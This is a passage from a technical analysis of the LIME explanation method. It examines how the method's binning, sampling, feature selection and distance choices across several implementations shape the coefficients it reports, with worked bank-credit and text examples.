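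The theory of tabular LIME assumes that every bin is equally likely. The code draws bins according to their frequency in the training data, as *Explaining the Explainer* notes for bins that are not quantiles. Quartile bins have equal frequencies only if few values are tied. When two quartiles coincide, the code merges them, and the remaining bins can have very different frequencies.

When bins are not equally likely, common bins count for more in the comparison, as with categorical columns. Suppose 60% of a bank's applicants have missed no payments, 20% have missed one, and 20% have missed more than one, with an average of four. Each missed payment lowers the score by 0.05. For an applicant with one missed payment, the other bins also average (0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 4)/0.8 = 1 missed payment, so the coefficient is zero. If the bins were equally likely, the other two would average 2 missed payments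 and the coefficient would be 0.05.

Ties can also make the code produce wrong values. If at least a quarter of a column's values equal its minimum, the lowest bin contains a single value. The code subtracts the bin's mean from that value and returns 0. For a column of ratings from 1 to 5 with many 1s, LIME therefore queries the model with a rating of 0.

The second error affects 0/1 columns that a user hasn't declared as categorical. If more than three quarters of the values are 1, all three quartiles equal 1 and the whole column falls into one bin. Its interpretable feature is then 1 in every sample, so its coefficient is exactly zero even if the model depends heavily on the column. LIME also sends the model fractional values such as 0.7 for that column. Declaring the column as categorical fixes both problems.

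Long tails also distort the sampling. Garreau and von Luxburg note that a truncated Gaussian generally has a different mean from the one LIME puts into it, and that Gaussian sampling can be a poor choice for heavy-tailed data such as financial returns. Suppose the bank's top income bin runs from 70 to 1,000, with a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 110. Truncating the Gaussian at 70 removes much of its left side, so LIME's draws average about 183. For the applicant with an income of 62, the income coefficient becomes −0.098, compared with −0.027 if the draws had the same mean as the data.

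LIME can compute the bins, means and frequencies from data other than the model's training data. A bank that gave LIME data on only its rejected applicants would get different bins, and so different coefficients, for the same model and the same person.

### Feature selection

All the theorems describe a regression on every feature, but for tabular data and text, the code by default first selects up to ten features and then fits the surrogate to those alone. According to the documentation, when the user asks for at most six features, the automatic setting uses forward selection, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit. When the user asks for more, the code fits all the features once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. For images, the default limit is 100,000 features, so the fit includes all superpixels and LIME selects only which ones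 to display.

On tabular data with bins, feature selection leaves the limit coefficients of the selected features unchanged, because the columns are independent after weighting. The surrogate's prediction for the instance changes, because the intercept absorbs only about a quarter of each omitted coefficient.

With finitely many samples, columns that the model does not use still get nonzero coefficients by chance, and LIME selects the largest of these. Suppose a model uses 3 of 100 columns and LIME shows 10. The other 7 bars belong to the unused columns with the largest coefficients. Each of these coefficients is typically at least 1.8 standard errors from zero, so it could easily be mistaken for a real effect.

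The two selection methods can also disagree. Forward selection ranks a column by how much variance it explains, which depends on both its coefficient and how often samples match the instance. If the instance belongs to a category that covers 2% of the training data, the column for that category needs a coefficient about three times as large as a quartile bin's to rank equally.

Selection has a larger effect on text because the word features are correlated. When LIME omits a word, the remaining words absorb part of its coefficient. Let ρ be the correlation between any two word features and K the number of words LIME keeps. Regressing an omitted word's feature on the kept ones gives each of them the coefficient

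ρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

In a long document, ρ is 1/3 with unlimited bandwidth and about 0.2 at the default. Each kept word's coefficient therefore rises by S/(K + 2) with unlimited bandwidth and by about S/(K + 4) at the default, where S is the sum of all the omitted coefficients.

For example, suppose LIME keeps ten words and omits 56 others that each have a coefficient of 0.01. At the default bandwidth, every kept coefficient rises by about 0.56/14 = 0.04, so a coefficient of −0.03 becomes +0.01. The difference between two kept coefficients doesn't change, so Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for comparing two words still holds after selection. But a single coefficient can change sign, and a word that the model ignores can get a clearly nonzero coefficient.

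Forward selection on text also favours words whose coefficients have the same sign as the sum of all the coefficients. It first picks the word with the largest absolute value of (1 − ρ)β_j + ρ Σ_k β_k, where the sum runs over all words. If the coefficients sum to 0.5, a word with +0.10 scores 0.18 and a word with −0.15 scores −0.02. A user who asks for very few words might therefore never see the word that counts most against the prediction.

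### Other bins, or none

Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, considers the choice of neighbourhood particularly critical for tabular data. It is usually defined through the kernel, but near the default kernel width, the bins matter much more. The package lets users replace quartiles with deciles or entropy-based bins, or turn binning off. The table shows the coefficient for a linear model with slope 1 and data spread evenly between −10 and 10.

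| Option | Instance at −7 | Instance at 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| quartile bins | −10 | 3.33 |
| decile bins | −7.78 | 5.56 |
| no bins | 5.77 | 5.77 |

Deciles follow the instance's value more closely than quartiles, and the formulas hold for both, with p = 10 instead of p = 4.

The entropy option fits a small decision tree to each column, using the training labels, and takes the tree's splits as bin edges. This produces at most eight bins, usually with unequal frequencies. It can work well when the model has a sharp cutoff. Suppose the score depends only on income and jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at 50 thousand, and the model approves applicants who score above 0.5. If the user supplies the model's decisions as labels, the tree puts a single edge at the jump. The income coefficient is then 0.4 for applicants above the cutoff and −0.4 for those below it.

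With the quartile bins from the earlier example, the jump lies inside the bin from 45 to 70. If four fifths of the incomes drawn in that bin are above 50, every applicant in it gets a coefficient of 0.19, including one with an income of 48 and a score of 0.2. However, real outcomes are noisier labels than the model's decisions, and the noise may lead the tree to create bins with very few training values. If such a bin holds 1% of the data, only about 50 of LIME's 5,000 samples fall in it.

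Without bins, LIME draws each numerical column from a normal distribution with that column's mean and standard deviation. It standardises the values before measuring distances and fitting the surrogate. For a linear model, each column's coefficient is its slope times its standard deviation, which is the same for every instance. If the bank's incomes have a mean of 56.5 and a standard deviation of 35, the income coefficient is 0.14 for everyone, compared with 0.003 for the applicant in the quartile version. About 5% of the sampled incomes would be negative. The samples are no longer confined to a finite box, so the convergence proof requires a model that is bounded everywhere, such as one that returns probabilities.

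Turning off the bins also changes which features LIME selects. When there are more than six, the code ranks them by the coefficient times the instance's standardised value. An applicant with an average income has a standardised income of zero, so LIME drops income first. For another applicant, it may keep income and show the same coefficient of 0.14.

The option `sample_around_instance` centres the normal distribution on the instance, as C-LIME does. With ten columns and the default kernel width, the weighted samples have a standard deviation of 0.92 times that of the data, so the neighbourhood is still wide. The option has no effect when binning is on, which is the default, and the documentation doesn't mention this.

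A user can also change the distance measure. An additive model's averages g(z) are exactly linear in the 0/1 features, so any weights computed from those features give the same coefficients. For other models, columns that the model ignores may not get zero coefficients under a new distance. That guarantee relies on the weight being a product with one factor per column, which is true for squared Euclidean distance but not for Manhattan or cosine distance.

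### Other implementations

The R version, described in *Package 'lime'*, uses Gower distance by default. For numerical columns, this is the average absolute difference between two inputs, with each column's difference divided by the column's range. The weight is 1 minus this distance, so the kernel width has no effect unless the user chooses another distance. Because the weight is a sum over the columns instead of a product, and depends on the values instead of their bins, neither the formula for additive models nor the exact zero for ignored columns applies.

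The error is small in a simple case with two columns spread evenly between 0 and 1, four bins, an instance at 0.125 in both columns, and a model that returns the value of the first column. With Gower weights, the first column's coefficient is −0.46 instead of −0.50, and the ignored column gets 0.01 instead of 0. With more columns, each one has less influence on the weight. According to the tidymodels release notes, the R version draws from a smoothed estimate of each column's distribution if the user turns off binning. This follows skewed data better than the normal distribution that the Python version uses.

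Garreau and von Luxburg mention two other R packages, iml and localModel. iml has no binning step and reports contributions to the prediction, which for a linear model are the slope times the feature's value. In the example with slope 1, these are −7 and 4.9, apart from any shrinkage from iml's Lasso fit. localModel computes new bins for every instance, so two applicants who share all their quartile bins can get different explanations, unlike in LIME.

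Implementations for text differ just as much. ELI5 uses the cosine similarity itself as the weight, so a sample missing three quarters of its words has a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.14 in the reference code. The weight still depends only on how many words are missing, so the symmetry behind the text formula holds.

Interpreto instead perturbs each word with probability 1/2, as LIME does with superpixels, so the image formulas describe its limit better than the text formulas. For a rule that needs four words, each word's coefficient at unlimited bandwidth is 0.125 instead of 0.20. Interpreto also explains logits (the scores that a classifier converts into probabilities) by default and uses only 100 samples. For a text with more than 100 distinct words, its regression would have more unknowns than observations.

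For images, the Xplique library from deel-ai uses 150 samples, Euclidean distance and a width of 45. According to its documentation, the width must grow with the input size, because otherwise all the weights fall close to zero. With 72 superpixels and equally weighted samples, using 150 samples instead of 1,000 makes the standard errors about 3.5 times as large.

### What a report should state

Someone who publishes a LIME explanation needs to state enough settings for a reader to work out what each coefficient compares:

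- the package and its version, the number of samples and the random seed
- the output explained, such as the probability or the logit of a named class
- the distance, the kernel width and the ridge penalty
- the number of features requested and the selection method
- for tabular data, the dataset given to LIME, the edges and frequencies of the bins, and which columns are categorical
- for text, whether LIME removes words or replaces them, and whether repeated words count as one feature
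- for images, the segmentation algorithm with its settings and seed, and the replacement colour.

For the applicant with an income of 62 thousand, the bar chart alone would show a coefficient of about 0.003 for "income between 45 and 70". With the bin edges and frequencies, a reader can tell that the coefficient compares this group's average score with the average for a mix of other applicants, two earning less than 45 thousand for every one earning more than 70 thousand.
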